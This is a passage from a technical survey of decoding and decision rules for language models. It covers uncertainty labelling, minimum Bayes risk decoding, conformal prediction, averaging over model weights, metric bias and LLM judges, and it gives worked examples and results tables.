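An UNSURE token is worth less if it is right, because the programmer spends time checking it, but does less harm if it is wrong. Let q be the probability that the programmer keeps the token. Its expected utility is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 with the label SURE, and 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 with the label UNSURE. SURE is the better label when q is above 0.7. If q is below 0.3, both utilities are negative and the token is not worth showing. In the experiments, the utility counted characters instead of tokens and added a penalty for each separate edit.

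A suggestion of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. For a single goal, dynamic programming quickly finds the best alignment and labelling together, but the system must use the same labelling for all the goals. Its optimiser therefore starts by giving each goal its own labelling, then adjusts the scores until the labellings agree.

If the programmer keeps a token under one possible goal, SURE might score 0.3 more than UNSURE for that token. If they delete it under another, UNSURE might score 0.7 more than SURE. The optimiser adds 0.5 to the score of UNSURE under the first goal and subtracts 0.5 from it under the second. UNSURE now leads by 0.2 under both goals, and each label's total score over the two goals hasn't changed. Because the adjustments always cancel out, the best labellings chosen separately for each goal can never have a lower total than the best shared labelling. When the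 separate labellings agree, the system has found the best shared one. They agreed more than 85% of the time. In the remaining cases the system chose the labels one by one, which may give a slightly worse result.

Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 completions from real files in four programming languages, using 31 samples for each from a 5-billion-parameter model. The table compares it with simpler ways of choosing the labels. Utility is relative to labelling everything SURE.

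| What the system labels UNSURE | Edited code labelled UNSURE | Unedited code labelled SURE | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 90.8% | 6.9% | 81.8 |
| Tokens with a probability below 0.7 | 63.8% | 65.0% | 58.4 |
| Tokens where the text so far has a probability below 0.7 | 89.9% | 23.5% | 83.5 |
| R-U-SURE's choice | 85.8% | 62.2% | 84.4 |

Measured by its own utility function, R-U-SURE did barely better than labelling almost everything UNSURE. But its labels were much more informative, because they flagged most of the code that needed changing and left most of the rest unflagged. The experiment took the contents of the original file as the "true goal" and didn't involve programmers at work.

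The same method can decide where a suggestion should stop. Used this way, it showed an average of 38.8 correct and 31.8 incorrect characters, compared with 23.7 and 22.6 for the best of the simpler rules. A third version listed function calls the programmer would probably need. It gave 3.56 correct tokens and 2.10 incorrect ones, compared with 3.00 and 4.60 for listing every call in the suggestion.

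All of this depends on how well the sampled programs represent what programmers want. The average utility of R-U-SURE's labels was 113.8 on the 31 samples used to choose them, 109.1 on a fresh sample from the model and 84.4 on the real file. The first drop comes from fitting the labels to a small sample. The second is about five times as large and comes from the difference between the model's programs and real ones, so more samples would not remove it. The optimiser also works only for utilities it can build up from small edits, so it can't treat two differently written programs as equivalent when they do the same thing.

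### Asking before answering

Labels let the user resolve the uncertainty after seeing the output, but a system could also ask first. If the assistant in the spreadsheet example knew which problem the user meant, it could return *a* for the formula, *b* for the layout and *g* for the figures. Its expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.79, which is 0.16 more than returning *b* without asking. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. Asking is worthwhile if doing so lowers the user's utility by less than 0.16.

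*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a way to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The reward is the utility the system can reach after a conversation with a simulated user, who may have limited patience. The gains from individual questions add up to the gain from the whole conversation, so rewarding the final result also rewards each question for what it reveals.

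A language model may not track the probabilities well on its own. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), pretrained models often fail to infer a user's hidden preferences, and further training can make their choices look Bayesian even if the computation behind them is not. Choices are weak evidence of beliefs. In the spreadsheet example, reply *b* is best whenever the probability of the formula is below about 0.70, so a model that returns *b* could be assigning the formula almost any probability in that range.

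*Position* (2026), a paper on systems built around language models, proposes a separate controller. The language model supplies predictions, while the controller keeps a probability for each unknown that matters to the task, updates it as evidence arrives and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It gathers more information only when the expected net benefit is positive.

### Tutoring strategies and review scores

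For some tasks, people can list a small number of states in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) does this for tutoring and peer review, where experts often disagree. In tutoring, the state is the strategy a good teacher would use next. The four options are focusing the pupil on the next step, probing their reasoning, telling them something about the solution, and saying something generic such as a greeting.

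1. TutorRL-7B, a model trained for tutoring, writes 32 replies to a pupil who has made a mistake in a mathematics problem.
2. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, estimates the probability of each strategy. Daheim and Gurevych trained it on about 9,000 replies by human teachers.
3. A third model, Qwen3-14B, acts as a judge. For each strategy, it rates every reply from 0 to 4 on teaching quality and on how well it fits that strategy.
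4. The system weights the ratings by the probabilities of the strategies and returns the reply with the highest average.

This takes 32 × 4 = 128 ratings, whereas MBR decoding would need 32 × 32 = 1,024 comparisons. It also avoids having to define how similar two replies are, which is hard when two very different replies can be equally good.

A separate reward model, trained to assess teaching quality, scored the chosen replies. "Pruned" means that the system left out the least plausible strategies, and "worst case" means that it chose the reply with the highest minimum rating over the remaining strategies.

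| Method | Reward | Preferred to a sampled reply | Preferred to the human teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled reply | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Expected utility | **0.892** | **54.3%** | **75.4%** |
| Expected utility, pruned | **0.892** | **54.3%** | 75.2% |
| Worst case | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

For peer review, the state is the score the paper deserves. Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen3 30B each wrote 64 reviews of every paper, and the same judge rated how good each review would be if the paper deserved a given score. On two sets of papers, one from the machine-learning conference ICLR and the other mostly from language-technology venues, choosing by expected utility beat plain sampling for all three models on all four qualities measured. Actionability improved most. On the ICLR papers, for example, Mistral's actionability score rose from 1.92 to 2.26 on a scale from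 1 to 4. Daheim and Gurevych suspect this is because actionability comes first in the judge's instructions.

The models that estimated the states were not very accurate. The tutoring model predicted the human teacher's strategy 47.3% of the time, and the peer review models predicted the right score about 30% of the time, partly because several strategies or scores may be reasonable. Averaging can still help when accuracy is low, because the rule uses all the probabilities and not only the top guess. Overconfidence is a bigger problem. Without further training, Qwen3-14B assigned nearly all the probability to a single score, so averaging over its distribution amounts to using only the most likely state.

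The study compared the rule only with sampling one output at random, not with maximum-probability decoding. It also doesn't separate the benefit of averaging over states from the benefit of having a judge pick among many outputs, as in best-of-N. One result suggests that most of the improvement came from the judge. When Daheim and Gurevych took the score probabilities for the ICLR papers from human reviews, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.6%, but the chosen reviews were not significantly better. If averaging over scores had caused the improvement, better probabilities should have increased it.

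### Planning for the worst plausible state

The pruned and worst-case methods rely on conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of states that probably includes the true one. The system finds a cutoff such that, in about 95% of examples whose true state is known, the classifier gave the true state at least that much probability. For a new input, it keeps every state whose probability meets the cutoff. Over many inputs, the set will contain the true state at least 95% of the time.

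The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones and that each input has a single true state. Tutoring violates the second assumption because two strategies can both be right. If several people have labelled the same examples, a modified method can allow for their disagreement, but its guarantee drops from 95% to 90%. The tutoring data had only one label per example.

Pruning the states to this set reduced the number of ratings needed, with little effect on quality. On average, the sets kept 77% of the tutoring strategies, 64% of the possible scores for ICLR papers and 47% of those for the other papers.

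The worst-case rule is far more sensitive than expected utility to which problems the set contains. In the spreadsheet example, it selects *a* if the set contains only the formula, *b* if the set also contains the layout, and *g* if the set contains all three problems. Expected utility selects *b* for both of the larger sets.

In tutoring, more than half of the sets contained the "telling" or "generic" strategies. The judge gave low ratings under those strategies, so they were usually the worst case, and the worst-case rule picked replies that suited them. Those replies were worse than a random sample. In peer review, the worst-case rule usually beat plain sampling, and with Qwen3 on ICLR papers it beat expected utility on most measures. But as the number of sampled Mistral reviews grew from 16 to 192, expected utility chose steadily better reviews, while the worst-case rule chose worse ones.

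These results leave room for caution. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that the right rule depends on what the decision maker wants. Someone who wants the highest average utility and has calibrated probabilities does best by acting as if those probabilities were correct. Someone else may want a level of utility guaranteed with, say, 95% probability. If that person knows only a set that contains the true state 95% of the time, the action with the best worst case over the set gives the strongest guarantee.

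Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the best such set depends on the utilities, so leaving out the least probable states can be a poor choice. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's guarantee must hold with a probability of at least 0.7, and a fourth reply has utilities of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 in the three states. If the set leaves out the figures, which are the least probable, the worst-case rule picks *b*, which guarantees a utility of 0.7. If the set leaves out the layout instead, the other two states still have a total probability of 0.7, and the fourth reply guarantees a utility of 0.8. Daheim and Gurevych built their sets from probabilities alone, so sets designed around the judge's ratings might have given the worst-case rule a fairer test.

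### Averaging over the model's weights

The model's weights are also uncertain. Training produces one set of weights, but others would fit the training data almost as well and give different probabilities, especially if there was little data. A Bayesian describes this uncertainty with a posterior q(θ), a probability distribution over the possible weights θ given the training data. Daheim and colleagues proposed averaging over this posterior in MBR decoding.

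Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability of text y under the weights θ. Averaging over the posterior gives a combined distribution over texts, and the expected utility of a candidate h is

Σ (average over θ of p_θ(y | x)) × u(h, y), summed over all texts y.

The utility u(h, y) does not depend on θ, so it can go inside the average, and the order of the sum and the average can be swapped:

average over θ of (Σ p_θ(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over all texts y).

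The swap is valid if utilities are never negative or stay within fixed limits. In the first form, the system pools the outputs of several models and runs ordinary MBR decoding on the pool. In the second, it computes the expected utility under each model and averages the results. Both need only sampled texts, so they also work with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

With limited samples, the two forms can select different outputs. If four models write ten texts each, comparing each text with the whole pool takes 40 × 40 = 1,600 comparisons. Daheim and colleagues reduced the computation for the second form by comparing texts only with those from the same model, which takes 4 × 10 × 10 = 400. This departs from the theory, because a text that only one model wrote is never compared with the other models' outputs.

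### Combining whole texts or single tokens

A system can also combine the models by averaging their next-token probabilities at every step, which gives a different distribution from averaging over whole texts. Suppose one model always produces "Monday morning" and another always produces "Tuesday evening". The first would follow either day with "morning", and the second with "evening". Averaging over whole texts gives these two replies a probability of 0.5 each. Averaging token by token gives them 0.25 each, and gives the same probability to "Monday evening" and "Tuesday morning", which neither model would produce alone.

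Averaging over whole texts takes account of which model would have written the text so far. After "Monday", only the first model remains plausible, so "morning" must follow. Token-level averaging gives both models equal weight at every step. It also requires running all the models together with access to their probabilities, but it produces one set of texts from the combined distribution, so it needs fewer comparisons afterwards.

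### Results with the same number of comparisons

Daheim and colleagues tested two approximations to the posterior. The first is a single bell-shaped distribution around one set of weights. The IVON training method estimates it with almost no extra computation, by learning how far each weight can move without harming the model. The second is a deep ensemble of four models from separate training runs, which takes four times as much computation to train.

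The table gives BLEU scores for translation with pooled outputs. Every entry uses 1,600 comparisons and 40 outputs, either all from one model or ten from each of four models.

| Training, language pair and source of outputs | One model | Four samples from a single peak | Four training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, English to German, sampling | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Fine-tuned, Turkish to English, sampling | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
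| From scratch, English to German, sampling | 24.30 | 24.31 | 24.70 |
| From scratch, English to German, beam search | 27.53 | 27.52 | 28.99 |
| From scratch, German to English, sampling | 34.53 | 34.59 | 36.03 |
| From scratch, German to English, beam search | 36.07 | 35.78 | 38.30 |

The single-peaked posterior helped when training started from Gemma 2B, a pretrained model, and adjusted only about 0.9 million added weights. It gave no reliable gain for models trained from scratch, where it sometimes scored slightly lower than a single model. Translation from English into Bemba and Rundi, two African languages with little training data, showed the same pattern. Using models from separate training runs improved the results in all of these tests.

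The fine-tuned model's gains also varied by task. In rating the similarity of two sentences, using four samples from the single peak instead of one model reduced the typical error from 0.284 to 0.271. On the XSum news summaries, the four samples beat the single model at the centre of the peak but performed about as well as one model trained in the ordinary way.

Daheim and colleagues found that averaging helped more when the models' outputs differed more from each other. Weights drawn from around one peak can give nearly identical models, so averaging them changes little. Drawing from a wider area around the peak made the outputs more varied and sometimes improved them. Token-level averaging followed the same pattern. In German-to-English translation with beam search, it scored 38.56 with separately trained models, 35.94 with weights drawn from around one peak, and 35.90 with one model and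 the same number of comparisons.

Pooling the outputs of different ready-made models also helped. In Czech-to-English translation, combining outputs from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B gave a BLEU score of 30.60, while the two models used separately averaged 28.65. But the pool held 20 outputs and each single model produced only ten, so some of the gain may come from having more outputs.

### Mathematics problems and the number of models

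A later experiment helps separate the benefits of averaging and of the training method. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 32 answers to each test problem. The vote was right 66.87% of the time with ordinary training and 68.31% with IVON using only the centre of the posterior. Drawing four models from the posterior and taking eight answers from each raised this to 68.69%. So about four fifths of the improvement came from the change in training, and averaging over the weights added only five correct answers out of 1,319.

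Averaging helped more with many more models, and the improvement reached 3.7% with 512 answers, eight from each of 64 models. That improvement depended on first setting to zero the 10% of added weights about which the posterior was most uncertain. Cong and colleagues suggest that random changes to those weights can badly disrupt the model. On a set of programming tasks, where the system compared 32 programs by similarity instead of voting, averaging over weights improved two of the four quality measures slightly and lowered the other two.

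## Whether agreement with other samples measures quality

More samples and more models improve the estimate of expected utility, but they cannot correct a utility that measures the wrong thing. Most utilities for text measure resemblance, so MBR decoding returns the candidate that agrees most with the other samples. Supporters treat agreement as a sign of quality because a model's mistakes tend to vary from sample to sample while correct content recurs. Critics object that samples can share a mistake, and that an output can resemble many others without being a good answer.

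Agreement tracks quality to some extent. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3.1 models 30 of their own responses to each request and told them to pick the most representative one, ignoring quality. GPT-4o then judged whether each response to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval was better than one from GPT-4. The smaller model won 37.3% of these comparisons, up from 34.2% with greedy decoding, and the larger one won 43.7%, up from 42.1%. The effect depends on how similarity is measured. In a test on five older Llama models, MBR decoding raised the win rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points when it counted shared words, but lowered it by 1.4 points when it compared embeddings.

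### Answers that fall between two groups

When a model's outputs form separate groups, the output most similar to all the others may not belong to any group. In the two-peaked curve of Eikema and colleagues, for example, squared error selects a point that belongs to neither peak. When they replaced squared error with a radial basis function, a utility that is close to 1 for nearby points and falls quickly towards 0 with distance, the best point moved to the top of the larger peak.

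A small example gives the same result. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to the number 0, 0.4 to 10 and 0.1 to 5. The expected squared error is lowest for returning 5, at 22.5, compared with 42.5 for 0 and 52.5 for 10. If the utility is instead exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the returned number and one drawn from the model, 0 is the best choice, with an expected utility of about 0.5, compared with 0.4 for 10 and 0.1 for 5.

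Eikema and colleagues show that this can happen with text too. In their example, a customer writes that a new router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt tells the model to reply with either instructions for fixing the router or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. The six candidates are two sets of instructions, three emails and one reply that mixes a few instructions with a line to send to the shop. Standard MBR decoding returns the mixed reply, the only one that breaks the prompt's rule. The utility here is BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate a text by comparing it with a reference.

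To measure how often the problem occurs, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of responses with OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. A third of the sets varied in what the speaker was doing (such as informing or asking), a third in emotion (six in all), and a third in format (a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table). Each set held 25 responses of each kind, which made 350,000 responses across all the sets. The researchers ran MBR decoding on each full set, then again on only the responses of the same kind as the first run's choice. If both runs chose the same response, it was the best of its kind.

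This happened in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the utility and 48.3% with BLEURT. A random choice would have passed 4% of the time, so the standard utilities retain some information about each kind of response. The test is also strict, because it counts the second-best of 25 responses as a failure even if it is nearly as good as the best. Real models may not spread their probability so evenly, and Eikema and colleagues note that a model might give nearly all of it to one kind of response.

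### Three repairs

Eikema and colleagues changed the utility in three ways, so that responses of different kinds would have less influence on each other's scores.

- A cut-off sets every utility below some threshold to zero or a small constant.
- Clustering sorts the responses into groups and runs MBR decoding within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings come from a network trained to place responses of the same kind close together. The system multiplies each utility by the similarity of the two embeddings.

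In the router example, suppose the utility between two different replies is 0.7 if they have the same format, 0.1 if one is an email and the other is a set of instructions, and 0.5 if one is the mixed reply. Each reply has a utility of 1 with itself. Suppose also that the similarity between two replies' embeddings is 1 if they have the same format, 0.1 if one is an email and the other is a set of instructions, and 0.5 if one is the mixed reply. The table gives the average utility of each reply.

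| Reply | Standard | Cut-off at 0.6 | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email | 0.52 | **0.40** | **0.80** | **0.45** |
| A set of instructions | 0.42 | 0.28 | excluded | 0.33 |
| The mixed reply | **0.58** | 0.17 | excluded | 0.38 |

All three repairs return an email, because emails form the largest group.

On the constructed sets, structure embeddings raised the share of choices that were the best of their kind by an average of 38.7 percentage points with BERTScore and 29.3 with BLEURT. Clustering did almost as well, and the cut-off raised the share by 11.7 and 5.6 points respectively. Structure embeddings and clustering had a large advantage in this test because the embedding network was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of response.

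Eikema and colleagues then tried the repairs on ordinary requests, without labels. They drew 30 samples per request from OLMo 2 and used BERTScore as the utility. Prometheus, a language model trained to judge other models' responses, compared the results with an older OpenAI model's responses on AlpacaEval and with GPT-4o's on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations.

| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
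|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | **97.0%** | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 76.3% | **90.0%** | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | **74.4%** |

The one large improvement, from 76.3% to 90.0%, is a difference of 11 questions out of 80, and the same method did slightly worse than standard MBR decoding over both turns. On AlpacaEval, the older model was so easy to beat that no method could improve much.

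If the repairs work by preventing compromises between different kinds of reply, they should help most where the samples vary most. Eikema and colleagues sorted the requests by how widely the embeddings were spread and found no clear trend. Compromise outputs are a real failure of similarity as a utility, but it remains uncertain how often they lower the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

### Scores that rise faster than quality

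Choosing the output with the highest score also selects for errors in the score. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 above average, half from higher quality and half from error in its favour. Evaluating the result with the same metric will therefore show an improvement twice as large as the real one.

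A different metric helps only if it makes different errors. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first metric, it will show an improvement of about 2.7 when the real improvement is about 1.8. Neural metrics for translation often have similar designs and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the effect in 14 language pairs, using 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table shows some of their results. MetricX and XCOMET are neural metrics, like COMET. MetricX estimates errors, so lower scores are better.

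| How the system chose | MetricX | XCOMET | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET | 1.25 | **89.9** | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | **87.4** | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | **58.6** |

The translations chosen with each metric scored best on that metric. Choosing with MetricX also raised the XCOMET score but lowered the chrF score by almost seven points. We can't tell from these scores alone which metric is right, because a good translation gets a lower chrF score if it uses different words than the reference.

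Kovacs and colleagues therefore asked human raters to mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen with a single neural metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they were significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese into English. Earlier studies had found that people preferred the output of MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency and style. Because newer models are already fluent, the errors introduced by the metric could now outweigh the benefit. Only one person rated each passage, and all the translations came from one model.

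One of their examples shows how selecting for agreement can favor a mistake. A customer calls to ask whether an order has shipped, and in the Chinese text the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Both MetricX and XCOMET selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX compares a candidate with the other samples without using the Chinese sentence, so a fluent mistake that appears in many samples gets a high score.

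Their remedy is to combine several metrics. The system ranks all 128 candidates by each metric and returns the one with the best average rank. In the shipping example, COMET and another metric gave the false translation low scores, which lowered its average rank. Human raters judged the best combination significantly better than greedy decoding, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Its advantage depends on the metrics having different biases. Kamigaito and colleagues averaged eight versions of one metric, which probably had similar biases.

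In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) later found the same bias in language model judges. Using Prometheus as the utility for Chinese-to-English translation raised Prometheus's own rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. They also report that a system using MBR decoding with COMET came first in every language pair of a 2024 translation competition by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluation.

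Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a model to predict COMET from other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected, and replaced the real COMET scores with its predictions. Among the strongest systems, this raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across all systems, it made practically no difference. None of the other metrics they tried did better than COMET, even though COMET had chosen the translations. The organisers of the 2025 competition published early results based on metrics in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), and warned that the ranking might be biased towards systems that use MBR decoding or similar methods.

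### The direction of the comparison

The reverse comparison that Sakai and colleagues tested, with the candidate and the reference swapped, is one part of a broader framework. They first divide every utility by the total over all pairs of candidates and pseudo-references, so that the results add up to one and work like joint probabilities. Write P(h, r) for the result for candidate h and pseudo-reference r. Standard MBR decoding returns the candidate with the highest

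Σ P(h, r) = Σ P(h | r) × P(r), summed over the pseudo-references r.

Here P(r) is the share of the total utility that involves r, rather than the language model's probability of r. It is high for a pseudo-reference that resembles many candidates. P(h | r) is the share of r's utility that comes from pairing it with h.

By Bayes' rule, the same joint probability is also P(r | h) × P(h). Multiplying the two versions and taking the square root gives a formula with four parts:

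P(h, r) = √(P(r | h) × P(h) × P(h | r) × P(r)).

Sakai and colleagues compute P(r | h) by swapping the two texts given to the metric, and raise each part of the formula to an adjustable power. A power of zero removes that part.

Suppose candidate A has utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 against two pseudo-references, and candidate B has 0.6 and 0.4. Standard MBR decoding returns A, whose total is 1.1 compared with 1.0 for B. The utilities sum to 1.5 for the first pseudo-reference and 0.6 for the second. If the system ignores P(r), it divides each utility by the sum for its pseudo-reference, so that both pseudo-references count equally. A's total is then 0.9/1.5 + 0.2/0.6 = 0.93, B's is 0.6/1.5 + 0.4/0.6 = 1.07, and the system returns B.

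The framework has a mathematical weakness. To recover standard MBR decoding, Sakai and colleagues set the powers of P(h | r) and P(r) to one and the others to zero, and drop the square root because they say it doesn't affect the ranking. But the root applies to each term before they are summed, so dropping it can change the ranking. In the example, the square roots of P(h, r) sum to 0.96 for A and 0.97 for B, which reverses the choice. The formula is best understood as a flexible scoring rule that includes standard MBR decoding as a special case.

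The translation tests used nine values from 0 to 2 for each power. Giving more weight to P(r), and so to typical pseudo-references, steadily improved BLEU and BERTScore but had mixed effects on chrF and COMET. The weight of P(h) made little difference, apart from small gains in BLEU and chrF. The patterns for a given metric were similar in translation, summarisation and image captioning, which suggests that MBR decoding's behaviour depends more on the utility than on the task.

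The direction of the comparison seems to matter little. BERTScore is the same in either order, so its improvement with the swapped comparison must come from the changed weighting. When Sakai and colleagues used the best weights from one year's English-to-German test on the next year's, chrF rose only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. Even this gain may not reflect better quality, because they used the same metric to choose and to evaluate the translations.

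### Scoring each output alone

Best-of-N tries to measure quality directly instead of inferring it from similarity, which is an imperfect sign of quality. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the system draws N responses, a reward model scores each using only the prompt and that response, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Increasing N raises the expected score, but with diminishing returns.

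Supporters of this approach can argue that averaging over pseudo-references is unnecessary. Once the other texts have been averaged over, a candidate's expected utility depends only on the input and the candidate. A scorer that could estimate this number directly would make the same choice with N scores instead of N² comparisons. It could also recognise a right answer that appears in only one sample. In the shipping example, a metric that uses the Chinese source but no reference selected a correct translation.

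The case for averaging is that a text is easier to judge with something to compare it to. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues tested this using language models as judges that can rate a response alone or against a reference answer. They drew 30 responses to each MT-Bench question from each of five Llama models. For best-of-N, the judge rated each response alone. For MBR decoding, it rated each response using every other response in turn as the reference, and they averaged the ratings. The table shows the average improvement over greedy decoding on a ten-point scale, as scored by GPT-4o.

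| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM 7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

MBR decoding did better in all 30 combinations of judge and model. With Prometheus 2 7B, it also improved the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for best-of-N.

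Wu, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the judges may be more accurate with a reference, or that averaging 30 ratings may smooth out their mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because best-of-N used a single rating per response. A fairer test would have the judge rate each response 30 times without a reference and average the results. GPT-4o may also share some biases with the judges, although its rankings of responses to the same question correlated only weakly with theirs (0.05 to 0.14).

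A better scorer can reverse the result. When Wu, Fernandes and colleagues ran best-of-N with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement was 0.34, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR decoding with the similarly sized Prometheus. Starling's training may have suited these conversations better. Starling also gives continuous scores, whereas Prometheus gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, which often can't separate 30 similar responses. Reward models like Starling can't take a reference, so the two methods can't be compared using Starling as the scorer for both.

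Kovacs and colleagues collected human ratings that allow a similar comparison in translation. MetricX has one version that uses references and another that scores a translation from its source alone. When its scores were averaged over 128 pseudo-references, the reference-based version agreed with human raters better than the source-only version in five of six language pairs, and almost equally well in the sixth. But both versions agreed only weakly with the raters, with correlations below 0.3, and the raters saw only translations that some decoding method had already selected.

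### Comparing outputs head to head

A scorer can look accurate on average and still be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The scores' correlation with the reference ratings was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better responses than others. That part of the agreement doesn't help best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

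Landesberg measures the usefulness of a judge by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice).

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons. If four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same score, the system has to choose at random, and the expected quality of its choice is 0.74.

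Asking the judge which of two responses is better removes most of these ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% with the same GPT-5 judge. About 500 of the pairs were easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful response. The gains were also less consistent when Landesberg tested choices among four responses. Still, much of the weakness of scoring responses one at a time seems to come from how the question is asked, rather than from the judge's inability to tell responses apart.

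Direct comparison also avoids rewarding resemblance. Like MBR decoding, it evaluates each candidate against the others, but a candidate can win every comparison while being unlike all of them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used it to choose among translations in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. Their judge compares every pair of candidates twice, once in each order, and the system returns the candidate with the highest number of wins minus losses. They trace the idea to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull, who proposed it for elections.

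They tested the method on eight translations per passage, taken from competing systems that human experts had rated. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method picked the highest-rated translation 36.0% of the time for English into Russian and 20.2% for English into Chinese. A random choice would succeed about 12.5% of the time. Metrics that score each translation alone succeeded between 11.0% and 18.2% of the time. The difference reflects both pairwise comparison and the type of model, since the judges were large general-purpose models and the metrics were much smaller, specialised ones. Pairwise judging with a weak model was unstable. For English into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the pairs when the two translations swapped places, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

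## How the results differ between question answering, translation, summarisation and speech

Two decision rules can return different outputs only if the model spreads its probability over several outputs, and the difference matters only if the loss function scores those outputs differently. Whether these conditions hold depends on the task. A trivia question has one short answer, which is either right or wrong, while a paragraph has many good translations and many slightly worse ones.

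### One experiment on several kinds of answer

Tomov and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing an output across tasks, using the same four models throughout. These were Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion. The tasks were answering general-knowledge questions with one answer (TriviaQA), answering questions with several correct answers (MAQA), translating Finnish sentences into English, and summarising news articles. They drew 20 samples for each input.

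The table below includes two methods not described earlier. Contrastive search generates text token by token, like greedy decoding, but penalises tokens that resemble the text so far. The vote on structures returns the most common structured answer among the samples, while the Bayes rule in the last row may construct an answer that is not among them.

The results are for Gemma 3 12B. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system returned, and a perfect answer scores 1. AlignScore is a neural network's rating of factual consistency. Higher numbers are better except for errors and losses.

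| Method | One answer: error | Several answers: Hamming loss | Several answers: F1 | Translation: COMET | Summary: Hamming loss | Summary: F1 | Summary: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.417 | 0.674 | **0.684** | 0.863 | 2.051 | 0.203 | 0.843 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.418 | 0.714 | 0.673 | 0.863 | 2.020 | 0.214 | 0.845 |
| One ordinary sample | 0.424 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.862 | 2.085 | 0.210 | 0.861 |
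| Contrastive search | 0.423 | 0.762 | 0.661 | 0.863 | 1.945 | **0.235** | 0.860 |
| Self-consistency | 0.418 | 0.706 | 0.678 | 0.863 | 2.071 | 0.200 | 0.860 |
| Vote on structures | **0.416** | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.863 | 1.955 | 0.186 | 0.844 |
| Lowest-risk sample | **0.416** | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.863 | 1.846 | 0.203 | 0.869 |
| Bayes rule | **0.416** | **0.601** | **0.684** | 0.863 | **1.597** | 0.231 | **0.889** |

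The largest gains are in Hamming loss, which the Bayes rule minimises directly. On the other measures, it gains less or nothing.

### Questions with one answer

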